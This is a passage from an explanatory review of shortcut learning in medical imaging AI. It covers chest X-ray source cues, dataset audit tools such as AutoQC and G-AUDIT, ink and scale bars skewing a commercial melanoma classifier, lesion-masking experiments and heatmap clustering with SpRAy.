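For networks trained on the lungs alone, nearly all the combined maps highlighted the lungs, but those images contained hardly anything else to highlight. In a more informative test, the team trained networks to identify an image's source as GitHub, a pneumonia collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), or one of the remaining six. The average F1 score for GitHub and RSNA was 0.93 with full images and 0.78 with the lungs alone. The lungs-only score for RSNA, which supplied most of the normal X-rays, was still 0.91.

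Cropping therefore weakened the clues to an image's source but did not remove them, and the heatmaps did not show this. The exact strength of the remaining clues is uncertain because source and diagnosis overlapped, so a network could have recognised many RSNA images from their healthy lungs alone.

The team also trained networks on COVID-19 images from GitHub and tested them on COVID-19 images from elsewhere, then did the reverse. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.90 using only the lungs, and the team concluded that they were recognising COVID-19 rather than the source. But RSNA supplied negative images for both training and testing, so a network that had learned to recognise RSNA images could also have done well. The team partly acknowledged this by describing the test as not completely free of bias.

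### Shortcut detectives

Cropping can't remove differences in contrast and sharpness, because they affect the lungs too. Zhang and colleagues developed networks, which they called shortcut detectives, to look for these two cues in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

They started with 46,894 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR that had no abnormal findings, and randomly split them into two equal groups. They altered the contrast of every image in one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. The network couldn't use signs of disease because all the X-rays were normal, and the random split made other systematic differences unlikely, so it had to learn the change in contrast. They trained separate networks for sharpness in the same way.

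Each contrast or sharpness detector then had to pass two tests on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. The first used 8,733 COVID-positive and 16,584 COVID-negative images from the same hospitals and months. A detector that could distinguish these groups might be responding to signs of COVID-19 instead of contrast or sharpness, so its AUC should be near 0.5. Across five network designs, the AUCs were 0.47 to 0.49 for contrast and 0.49 to 0.56 for sharpness, which the team accepted as close enough.

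For the second exam, the researchers planted the cue in either the positive or the negative images. The AUC was 1.00 when the positive images had the cue and 0.00 when the negative images had it. Both values mean the two groups were perfectly separated, but in the second case the negative images ranked above the positive ones.

The first test is valid only if the Henry Ford images are free of the two shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues had good reasons to expect this, including that a model trained on these images had performed consistently at other hospitals. The second test doesn't establish how small a natural difference the detection methods can find.

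The team then applied the detectives to public and private COVID-19 datasets. They also trained two ordinary COVID-19 classifiers, one on COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled from several sources, and one on the Henry Ford images. The table gives the AUC of each network, with results for the DenseNet version of the detectives.

| Test data | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Classifier trained on COVIDx | Classifier trained on Henry Ford |
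|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | – |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.78 (internal) |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV (Valencia) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The detectives had never been trained on COVID-19 labels, but the sharpness detective ranked the positive image higher in 84% of COVIDx pairs. DeGrave and colleagues had paired COVID-19 images from the Valencia region with negatives from a separate collection. Zhang and colleagues took both positives and negatives for Valencia from the same 11 hospitals and the same three months, and the detectives' scores differed little between the two groups.

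Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by their internal scores would have picked the wrong one. The Henry Ford score of 0.78 is also close to the AUC of 0.80 that Castiglioni and colleagues reported using positive and negative X-rays they had collected themselves. Maguolo and Nanni singled out that result in 2020, and it was far below the scores of most other COVID-19 detectors of the time.

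The comparison doesn't prove that contrast and sharpness caused the COVIDx classifier to fail. COVIDx may contain other shortcuts, such as text and patient age, and the team did not retrain the classifier on images with corrected contrast and sharpness.

A heatmap would have done little to reveal these cues, because they affect the whole image rather than a single patch. Sourget (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Mask of truth*. SHAP maps highlighted pacemakers in X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, but SHAP explains one image at a time, so it may miss scanner noise that runs through a whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues add that a heatmap requires a trained model, so it can't be used to check the data before training.

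### Dataset audits before training

More recent tools check for a wider range of problems. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a free program developed and tested on X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. It can flag side views, unusual image proportions and poor-quality images for review or exclusion. It also corrects rotation, crops borders, reduces differences in pixel intensity between manufacturers, and replaces text and markers with a plausible background.

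On X-rays from other datasets, AutoQC removed all annotations from 88.5% of images. Another 8.9% had none, so it fully cleaned about 97% of the images that needed it. In 0.47% of images, it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for an annotation and painted over part of the lungs.

Its quality check caught only 34.0% of poor images, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. Among images without those defects, it caught all the poor ones, including those with very low contrast or excessive sharpness. Because the check assesses each image separately, it would probably accept a dataset in which all the positive X-rays were slightly sharper than the negatives but still of good quality. A shortcut detective would be the better test for that problem.

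AutoQC is also useful because hospital records can be unreliable. Selby and colleagues found that the field describing an X-ray series gave the view in only 56.5% of files, and in 2.9% of those it would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one.

To test whether removing text matters, the team trained networks to recognise the type of frontal view. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the team removed the text from the test images, so it had been relying on the text. Networks trained on cleaned images did well on test images with or without text. Because the networks classified views rather than diseases, the experiment doesn't show how much AutoQC would improve diagnosis at a new hospital.

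Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, introduced G-AUDIT in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. The method ranks recorded attributes of each image, such as the patient's age or the year of collection, by how likely a model is to use them as shortcuts. It measures each attribute's utility, meaning how much it reveals about the diagnosis, and its detectability, meaning how well a network can infer it from the image.

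Utility is based on mutual information:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. In the invented example of North and South hospitals, half the patients had pneumonia, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the hospital is known, the chance of pneumonia is either 90% or 10%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. It would be zero if pneumonia were equally common at both hospitals. G-AUDIT also adjusts this value for chance and the number of categories.

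To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a network to predict the attribute from the image, then calculates the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. If the disease affects the image, a network might infer the hospital by recognising the disease, which was the problem with Teixeira and colleagues' source test. G-AUDIT avoids this by training a separate network within each diagnosis. This safeguard fails under worst-case confounding, because each diagnosis then has only one source and the network can predict it without using the image. Utility would still be at its maximum, which is a sufficient warning of the confounding.

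Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with the diagnoses grouped into malignant and benign. They excluded images with missing records.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
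| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it is both easy to detect in the image and informative about the diagnosis. Skin colour was moderately detectable but gave no information about the diagnosis in this dataset, while age was informative but hard to infer. Year and the image's original height and width ranked highest on both measures, probably because they indicate the camera or clinic. The team had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network must have inferred the original dimensions from other traces in the picture.

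The utility values look small, so the team estimated how much harm a shortcut of that strength could do. They added an artificial watermark whose link to the diagnosis was similarly strong, trained a classifier, and reversed the link in the test images. AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since the watermark was perfectly detectable and a link is unlikely to reverse completely in real hospitals.

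G-AUDIT doesn't require the cue to be visible to a person. Its forerunner, presented in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), reliably identified nearly imperceptible planted artifacts. But someone still has to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate part of the diagnosis.

The attribute must also be in the records. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT could automatically find cues such as the chest drains that earlier researchers discovered by inspection, but someone would first have to label the drains, as Oakden-Rayner did by hand. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of two skin clinics that used different cameras, where one clinic regularly placed rulers in its photographs. G-AUDIT could detect the difference in cameras from the image dimensions, but none of the seven attributes in the skin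 audit recorded whether a ruler was present.

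## Surgical ink and a market-approved melanoma classifier

Surgical ink is another cue that dataset records usually leave out. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, searched for it in all 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, the skin collection that Drenkow and colleagues audited, and traced the marks by hand. They found ink in 621 images (2.5%) but did not break this number down by diagnosis.

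Dermatologists examine moles with a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light that shows colours and structures just below the surface of the skin. If a mole looks suspicious, the doctor may draw beside it with a surgical pen, usually in gentian violet, to show where to take the biopsy. Doctors have less reason to mark moles they plan to leave alone, so a collection of dermoscopic images (photographs taken through a dermatoscope) could contain more ink around melanomas than around benign moles.

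In 2018 dermatologists at Heidelberg University tested whether surgical ink affected Moleanalyzer-Pro, a classifier sold by the German company FotoFinder that had been approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. Unlike DeGrave and colleagues, they could test an existing product instead of a reconstruction.

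### The same moles with and without ink

The team photographed 107 benign moles, drew on the skin beside them with a surgical pen, and photographed them again. For 23 melanomas, they added the ink to the photographs digitally. They also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink, which gave three sets of 130 images of the same lesions.

| Images | Moles correctly called benign | Specificity | Melanomas detected | AUC |
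|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 90 of 107 | 84.1% | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 49 of 107 | 45.8% | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 104 of 107 | 97.2% | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 and the mean melanoma score of the benign moles from 0.16 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without ink, 22 of the classifier's 39 alarms (56%) were melanomas, compared with 23 of 81 (28%) with ink. The difference would matter more in a clinic where melanoma is rarer. Among 1,000 lesions that include 10 melanomas, the same specificities would give about 157 false alarms without ink and 537 with it.

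Photographing the same moles twice rules out the possibility that the marked moles simply looked more like melanomas. It also makes the result statistically stronger. Suppose b moles changed from a benign result to a melanoma result when marked, and c moles changed the other way. The table shows that b − c = 41. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the moles that changed:

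χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The evidence is weakest when c is as large as possible. The classifier labeled only 17 unmarked moles as melanoma, so c can be at most 17, which makes b 58. Then χ² = 41² / 75, or 22.4, and the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is about two in a million.

Retaking a photograph can also change the result, even without ink. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues later tested Moleanalyzer-Pro on 2,744 images of 385 lesions, with repeat photographs, rotations and two levels of zoom. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of repeat images, and the score moved up or down by an average of 0.10. At that rate, about 8 of the 107 moles would change class, some to melanoma and some to benign. With ink, at least 41 moles changed from benign to melanoma and the mean score rose by 0.38,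 so ordinary variation between photographs can't explain the changes seen with ink.

The digital ink on the melanomas could affect only the sensitivity and AUC of the marked set. It doesn't affect the drop in specificity, because all 107 benign moles had real ink. The team compared real and digital ink on 20 moles and found similar effects, but 20 moles are too few to rule out a modest difference.

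The melanoma results are much less certain because there were only 23 cases. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100% because of a single melanoma, and the 95% confidence interval for the 100% figure extends down to 85.7%.

### Why AUC fell less than specificity

With ink, AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, although specificity almost halved. The 107 moles and 23 melanomas form 2,461 pairs of one mole and one melanoma. The classifier ranked about 76 of these pairs wrongly without ink and about 192 with it, so it still ranked more than nine in ten correctly.

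AUC and specificity differ because every lesion in the marked set had ink. If ink had raised all the scores without changing their order, AUC would have stayed the same, but the scores of many moles would have crossed the threshold for a melanoma result. A clinic that inked every lesion could recover some of the lost specificity by choosing a higher threshold.

That would not work well in a clinic that inks only some lesions, because the classifier would have to distinguish marked moles from unmarked melanomas. The study did not report an AUC for this combination, but it would probably be lower than 0.922. Rudolph and colleagues made a similar comparison with chest tubes, and CheXNet's performance fell close to chance.

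Specificity was higher on the cropped images (97.2%) than on the unmarked ones (84.1%), although neither set contained ink. Cropping also removed surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change could have raised specificity. Comparing marked images with unmarked ones therefore measures the effect of ink better than comparing marked images with cropped ones.

### Four heatmaps and 107 pairs

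The Heidelberg team suspected ink before they made any heatmaps, since their experiment required someone to draw on the moles. They then used heatmaps to check whether the marks were responsible for the false alarms.

Winkler and colleagues used plain gradient maps, and their paper includes maps of four marked moles. In two, the classifier appeared not to use the ink, and in the other two the map mainly highlighted the ink. They concluded that the maps linked the blue marks to the increase in false positives.

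The heatmaps agree with the paired photographs, which also showed that ink did not change the result for every mole. Only the photographs show how often ink changed the result and how much it raised the scores. They could also have provided a good test of the heatmaps, by checking whether the moles whose ink was brightest in the heatmaps were those whose scores had risen most.

The maps also do not show which property of the ink matters. A bright purple line could mean that the classifier had learned to recognise pen marks, or that it had mistaken purple for the colour of a melanoma. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out this general limitation of heatmaps in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*.

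The study did not include a cross-site test, which might easily have missed the problem anyway. Ink would have no effect at a hospital that photographs moles before marking them. If another hospital marked 20% of its benign moles before photographing them, and these results applied there, specificity would fall from 84.1% to about 76.4%. Researchers could reasonably attribute a drop of that size to more difficult moles or a different camera.

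### Heatmaps averaged over thousands of images

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), at the University of California, San Francisco, tried in *Global Saliency* to make heatmap evidence about ink less dependent on a few examples. They used 12,563 ordinary clinical photographs of skin lesions, not dermoscopic images, and trained a network to choose among seven diagnostic categories. A second network outlined the ink in each photograph, so the team could average the heatmap values over the inked pixels and compare the averages between diagnoses.

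Heatmap values on the ink were consistently higher for melanoma than for most other diagnoses, and possibly also for benign moles and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that is often brown. The team suspected that the network treated ink as evidence for melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis. To check, they measured accuracy as they gradually included images with higher heatmap values on the ink. Accuracy rose for those two diagnoses (rank correlation 0.81) and fell for the others (−0.89), as one would expect if ink made the network more likely to give those two answers.

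The heatmaps were less reliable as a general warning of errors. When the team combined all the diagnoses, some ways of calculating the ink values did not predict errors at all. This may be partly because relying on ink helps with some diagnoses and hurts with others.

An image-editing test gave more direct evidence. The team hid the lesion by replacing everything except the ink with the image's average colour. The network still gave the same diagnosis for 52% of the images. Some of these matches could be coincidences, because the network had to choose one of seven categories even for a nearly blank image. But a network trained on data with the same proportion of inked images in every category switched to "Other" for 79% of the images, a more sensible response when there is no lesion to see.

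### Did the classifier learn ink from its training images?

The experiment showed that ink raised Moleanalyzer-Pro's scores. Winkler and colleagues suggested that this may be because ink was more common in the melanoma images used to train the classifier, but they did not inspect those images for ink.

Pfau and colleagues found that the link between ink and melanoma in their own data was fairly weak.

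| Diagnosis | Images with ink |
|---|---|
| Melanoma | 58% |
| Benign mole | 48% |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 58% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% |
| Actinic keratosis | 76% |

Ink appeared on 58% of melanomas and 48% of benign moles, so calling every inked lesion a melanoma would separate the two with an AUC of only 0.55. Ink was also more common with basal cell carcinoma than with melanoma, yet the network seemed to treat it as a sign of melanoma. The team thought that differences in how often ink appeared had biased the network, but also proposed that ink looks like skin pigment, which could explain why melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis stood out. They said further experiments would have to confirm this.

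If Moleanalyzer-Pro made the same mistake, ink would be a serious source of error without being a shortcut in the usual sense. This affects the remedy, because balancing ink across diagnoses would remove any link between ink and diagnosis in the training data but might not stop a network from confusing violet ink with pigment.

The closest attempt at replication shows that a link between ink and melanoma in the training data is enough to produce a similar failure. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, obtained the Heidelberg photographs but not the classifier or its training data, which are proprietary. They trained a different network, EfficientNet-B3, on public ISIC images. To make the link strong, they removed every benign image that showed ink and added 20 altered copies of each melanoma image that showed ink.

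Over six training runs, this network averaged an AUC of 0.990 on the unmarked Heidelberg images and 0.902 on the marked ones. The drop was larger than in the original study. However, the researchers had skewed the data to reproduce the Heidelberg result, so the similarity is not independent evidence about how Moleanalyzer-Pro came to respond to ink.

They then tried to make the network discard information about ink. The most effective method, Learning Not to Learn, adds a second output that predicts whether an image contains ink. Leaving out a further term that encourages uncertainty about the ink, the training objective is:

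L = L_melanoma − μ L_ink

L_melanoma is the penalty for wrong diagnoses and L_ink is the penalty for wrong predictions about ink. The ink output is trained to reduce L_ink, while the layers that extract features from the image are trained to increase it. The constant μ sets the strength of this push to increase L_ink. If training succeeds, the features still help to identify melanoma but no longer reveal whether ink is present.

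This raised the AUC on marked images from 0.902 to 0.957, with no loss on unmarked ones (0.991). The network still did worse when ink was present. The method also requires every training image to be labelled for ink. The researchers used colour to find candidates and then checked the labels by hand.

### Keeping ink out of the picture

Winkler and colleagues recommended that doctors avoid ink in any image they plan to give a classifier. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei thought it highly unrealistic to expect every dermatologist to change their habits. They also noted that cropping takes time and needs an experienced dermatologist to avoid cutting off important parts of the image. The Heidelberg group later tested scale bars in the same way as ink.

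*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that distinguishes invasive from in situ melanomas. The researchers kept inked images in their dataset. Because all the lesions needed surgery, they thought ink was probably less of a problem than when comparing melanomas with benign moles. They acknowledged that doctors might still mark the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often.

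FotoFinder, the maker of Moleanalyzer-Pro, now tells doctors not to use the melanoma score within 30 mm of "contaminations or markings (e.g. tattoos)" in its manual for version 6.1 (FotoFinder, 2024). FotoFinder classes scores of 0.2 or less as inconspicuous and scores of 0.5 or more as conspicuous. By these limits, ink moved the mean score of the benign moles in the 2019 study from inconspicuous to conspicuous.

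A warning in the manual doesn't show whether the company has made the network less sensitive to ink. Zimmermann and colleagues later reported an AUC of 0.947 for the product, but the only variations they tested were zoom, rotation and repeat photographs, so their results don't show this either.

The online version of the product also offers a heatmap, which FotoFinder advertises on its *Moleanalyzer pro* product page as a way to understand how the AI reached its score and whether artifacts may have influenced it. The heatmap is of limited use for ink, because a doctor can already see a violet line, and a dark patch over the line on the heatmap would not establish that the ink left the score unaffected. The doctor could find out more by cleaning the skin and taking another photograph, or avoid the problem by photographing the mole before marking it.

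## Rulers and coloured patches in skin-image datasets

Dermatologists often hold a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so a ruler in a photograph, like surgical ink, can be a clue to the diagnosis. A skin-cancer network that reportedly learned to associate rulers with malignancy is often cited as an example of AI going wrong, but there is little published evidence that this happened. Researchers later tested scale bars directly and looked for other cues in public skin datasets, including coloured patches stuck to the skin beside benign moles.

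### Where the ruler story came from

A Stanford University team trained the network in the story on nearly 130,000 images and reported in *Nature* in February 2017 that it recognised skin cancer about as well as 21 dermatologists. Later that year Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that concerned them, and that the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler.

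Novoa gave the same account in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, saying that images with rulers in the team's dataset were more likely to be malignant. Neither article mentions a heatmap, gives the number of images with rulers or describes a test in which the team added or removed rulers.

Researchers often cite a commentary that Novoa co-wrote, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), as the source of the claim. It is a three-page reply to two letters about skin-lesion classifiers. Its abstract discusses the accuracy, scalability and generalizability of the classifiers but does not mention rulers.

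Novoa's description is plausible, but it could also fit a network that ignored rulers. Suppose 60 of 100 images with rulers show cancer, compared with 20 of 100 without. A perfect classifier that used only the lesions would label 60% of the first group malignant and 20% of the second, so it would be "more likely" to label an image with a ruler malignant because more of those images show cancer. To show that the network relied on rulers, the team would have had to compare the network's scores for benign lesions with and without rulers, or add a ruler to an image and see whether the score changed.

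Later versions of the story were more definite. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018), an article about a list of AI systems that had met their targets in unintended ways, included it. *Algorithms Gone Wild* (2022), a post on a university course blog, said that the rulers had boosted the network's accuracy. Novoa had not said this in either interview, and showing it would require measuring accuracy with and without the rulers.

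### Six scale bars on the same moles

The Heidelberg group that had studied surgical ink later ran this kind of test on Moleanalyzer-Pro, which by then had been trained on more than 150,000 images. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) used 130 images, showing 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to make six new versions of the set, giving 910 images including the originals.

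| Measure | No scale bar | With a scale bar |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 87.9% | 0% to 43.9% for four bars; no significant fall for the other two |
| Sensitivity | 87.0% | 87.0% to 95.7%; no significant change for any bar |
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.520 and 0.848 for two bars; no significant fall for the other four |

The classifier correctly classified 94 of the 107 benign moles without a bar, but classified all of them as melanomas with the most harmful bar. Sensitivity was at most 22 of 23 in every set, so even with this bar the classifier missed at least one melanoma.

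At least two of the four bars that lowered specificity did not significantly lower AUC. With those bars, a higher threshold could probably have restored much of the lost specificity, as with the ink. A higher threshold would not have worked for the bar with an AUC of 0.520, because the classifier ranked melanomas above moles only slightly more often than chance.

Two of the six bars had no significant effect on specificity, so the classifier is unlikely to have learned a general rule that rulers mean cancer. It must have responded to something about the appearance of particular bars. Those bars may have resembled ones that were more common beside melanomas in the training images, or their lines may have looked like structures within a melanoma. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it measured the effect on every lesion without a heatmap.

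Researchers have also tested Moleanalyzer-Pro on dark corners, which appear when the round lens of a dermatoscope doesn't fill the frame. *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Sies and colleagues in which small and medium dark corners made little difference, but large ones significantly reduced specificity.

According to Pewton and colleagues, Cassidy and colleagues trained many networks on images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, and the networks' Grad-CAM maps frequently highlighted rulers, measurement overlays, hair and air pockets. These maps support the idea that rulers can influence a skin classifier, but they came from other networks, so they don't confirm Novoa's account of the Stanford one.

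### Classifying images with the lesion hidden

A broader way to look for shortcuts is to hide the lesion and see whether a network can still learn the diagnosis. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) did this with 2,594 images from ISIC and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a collection for teaching dermatologists. Maguolo and Nanni later similarly blacked out the lungs in chest X-rays.

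The team removed information in three stages, training and testing a separate set of networks at each. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Next they covered the outline with a black box. Finally, to hide the lesion's size, they enlarged small boxes to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 by 299 image.

In the follow-up *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) also removed the background. They replaced every pixel outside the lesion with the corresponding pixel from the average training image, so that all images had the same surroundings. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs.

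| Visible part of the image | ISIC, original background | ISIC, average background | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas, original background | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas, average background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

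The networks still had an AUC of 0.711 when about 70% of the image was hidden. Bissoto and colleagues contrasted this kind of result with the AUC of 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved on 100 complete images. The comparison is loose, since the dermatologists saw different images and the networks had trained on other images from the collection they were tested on. As a check, the team also trained a network on completely black images, and it had an AUC of 0.50.

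The largest boxes did not remove every trace of the lesion. If a lesion needed a box bigger than 250 pixels, the team kept the bigger box, so its size showed that the lesion was large. The box also followed the lesion's position. With the average background, the box's size and position were almost the only things that varied between images, and the AUC was still 0.598. The background therefore accounts for only part of the 0.711. Some of its contribution may also be legitimate. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the skin around a lesion can provide useful context.

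The results on the Atlas images suggest that cross-site tests can miss shortcuts. Networks trained on ISIC with the largest boxes did as well on the Atlas (AUC 0.715) as on new ISIC images (0.711), so what they had learned worked on both collections. A developer who tested only the ordinary network would have seen AUC fall slightly, from 0.863 to 0.835, and could easily have missed the problem.

Another skin classifier did much worse on images from a new source, but that didn't identify a shortcut either. *What is AI?* (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020) describes a network by Han and colleagues with a reported AUC of 0.91. When Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues tested it on ISIC images, it correctly diagnosed only 29 of 100 lesions. The network had to choose among 12 diagnoses, so guessing would have been right about 8 times in 100, and the result is not directly comparable with an AUC.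 The poor result could reflect unfamiliar cameras or patients as well as artifacts.

The lesion-removal experiments also don't show how much an ordinary classifier uses the background. Their networks had only the background to learn from, and might have ignored it if the images had included the lesion. Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2020), in *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, instead hid the edges and kept the lesion. They trained networks to distinguish melanomas from benign moles in 7,818 ISIC images.

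| Visible part of the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.948 |
| Centre, with 30% of the image hidden around the border | 0.937 |
| Lesion and a thin margin of skin | 0.930 |
| Crop around the lesion, enlarged | 0.955 |

Hiding the border or the surrounding skin reduced AUC by less than 0.02, though both differences were statistically significant. The edges of these images therefore add little that a network can't learn from the lesion. The network trained on complete images may still rely on the edges, because a network can use a convenient cue it doesn't need.

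Nunnari and colleagues also examined Grad-CAM maps and found that networks tended to focus on healthy skin when they detected no malignant features. The researchers took this as a sign that networks use any area that might support a decision. If so, a bright area outside a benign mole could mean that the network detected nothing suspicious in the mole, so the highlighted skin does not necessarily contain a shortcut.

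### Searching for the cue

In the 2020 follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues tried to identify the cues in the background. They labelled seven artifacts by hand in all 3,466 images and trained networks to detect each one. They also tested these networks after covering 90% of the pixels.

| Artifact | AUC on ISIC | AUC on ISIC, 90% hidden | AUC on Atlas after training on ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 |
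| Hair | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 |
| Gel border | 0.934 | 0.796 | – |
| Gel bubbles | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 |
| Ruler | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 |
| Ink | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 |
| Coloured patch | 0.982 | 0.979 | – |

All seven artifacts were decodable, and rulers and patches were among the easiest to detect. But none of the artifacts, including rulers, had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. The correlation may be stronger in other skin datasets. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier work by Mikołajczyk and colleagues that found a strong correlation between lesion type and artifacts such as ruler marks and black frames.

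Bissoto and colleagues considered two explanations for why networks did so well without the lesion. The networks might combine many weak cues, or they might use differences in equipment and procedure that people can't see. The team thought the second was more likely, but noted that both could be true.

Heatmaps did not settle the question. The team tried guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient map, but it did not work with their complex network, and Grad-CAM's maps were too coarse. The team also had doubts about covering parts of the image to see whether the score changed, since a blur might have no effect on the network and a solid block of colour might distort its output.

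They instead chose images with obvious artifacts and looked for others that the network had given similar features. The network trained on complete images seemed to respond to oval outlines, whether they came from a dark corner, a gel bubble, an ink mark or the edge of a large lesion. Networks trained with boxes over the lesions grouped images mainly by the lesion's size and position. The network trained with the original background still visible also grouped images with patches of similar colours. Another network, trained with the average background in place of the skin and patches, still grouped images that had originally contained patches, apparently because their layouts were similar.

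To test what would happen if the artifacts were more informative, the team built "trap sets". They strengthened the correlations between artifacts and malignancy in the training images and reversed them in the test images. An Inception-v4 network did very well on the training and validation images but had an AUC of only 0.526 on the trap test.

The same network, whose performance fell almost to chance when the artifacts became misleading, scored 0.785 on the Atlas. A developer with only that external result might have thought the network was a reasonable classifier.

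Learning Not to Learn, the method that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei later used successfully for ink, was less effective against all seven artifacts at once. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, it raised the AUC on the trap test from 0.447 to 0.514 and on the Atlas from 0.722 to 0.760. Replacing the background raised the AUC on the trap test more, to 0.624, but slightly reduced it on the Atlas, to 0.705. It also can't remove hair, gel bubbles or rulers that lie across the lesion.

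### Clustering heatmaps

The heatmaps in most of these studies explain one image at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that individual maps can't show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues, and researchers use the name for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason.

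Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, looks for patterns across many heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). It has five main steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, for example all the images of benign moles. SpRAy usually uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's score among the inputs to each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.
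2. Shrink the heatmaps to a coarser grid. This step is optional, but it makes them easier to compare.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones that most resemble it.
4. Use the network of links to divide the heatmaps into clusters.
5. Look at the images in unusual clusters to find out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which in its simplest form is:

L = D − A

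A has a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 everywhere else. The diagonal of D lists each heatmap's number of links. An eigenvector of L assigns one number to each heatmap, and multiplying the eigenvector by L scales all of these numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, linked heatmaps have similar numbers, so the numbers can serve as coordinates for finding clusters.

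Suppose three heatmaps highlight the mole and are all linked to each other, while two others highlight a coloured patch and are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. There is one zero for each separate group, and the large gap after the second value suggests two clusters. Real groups are rarely completely separate, but the method can tolerate some overlap. If a weak link with a value of 0.1 joined the two groups, the second eigenvalue would rise only to about 0.08, and the gap would still be obvious.

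Lapuschkin and colleagues use this gap to decide which clusters to examine. A reviewer might then need to check only a few images from each cluster instead of thousands of heatmaps. This also reduces the risk of drawing conclusions from a few striking examples, such as the four published heatmaps of surgical ink.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) tested SpRAy on handwritten digits after giving 20% of the images in each class a distinctive colour. For this test, it linked each heatmap to four neighbours and used the two smallest eigenvalues. It also used SpRAy to search ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, for suspicious cues that nobody had planted.

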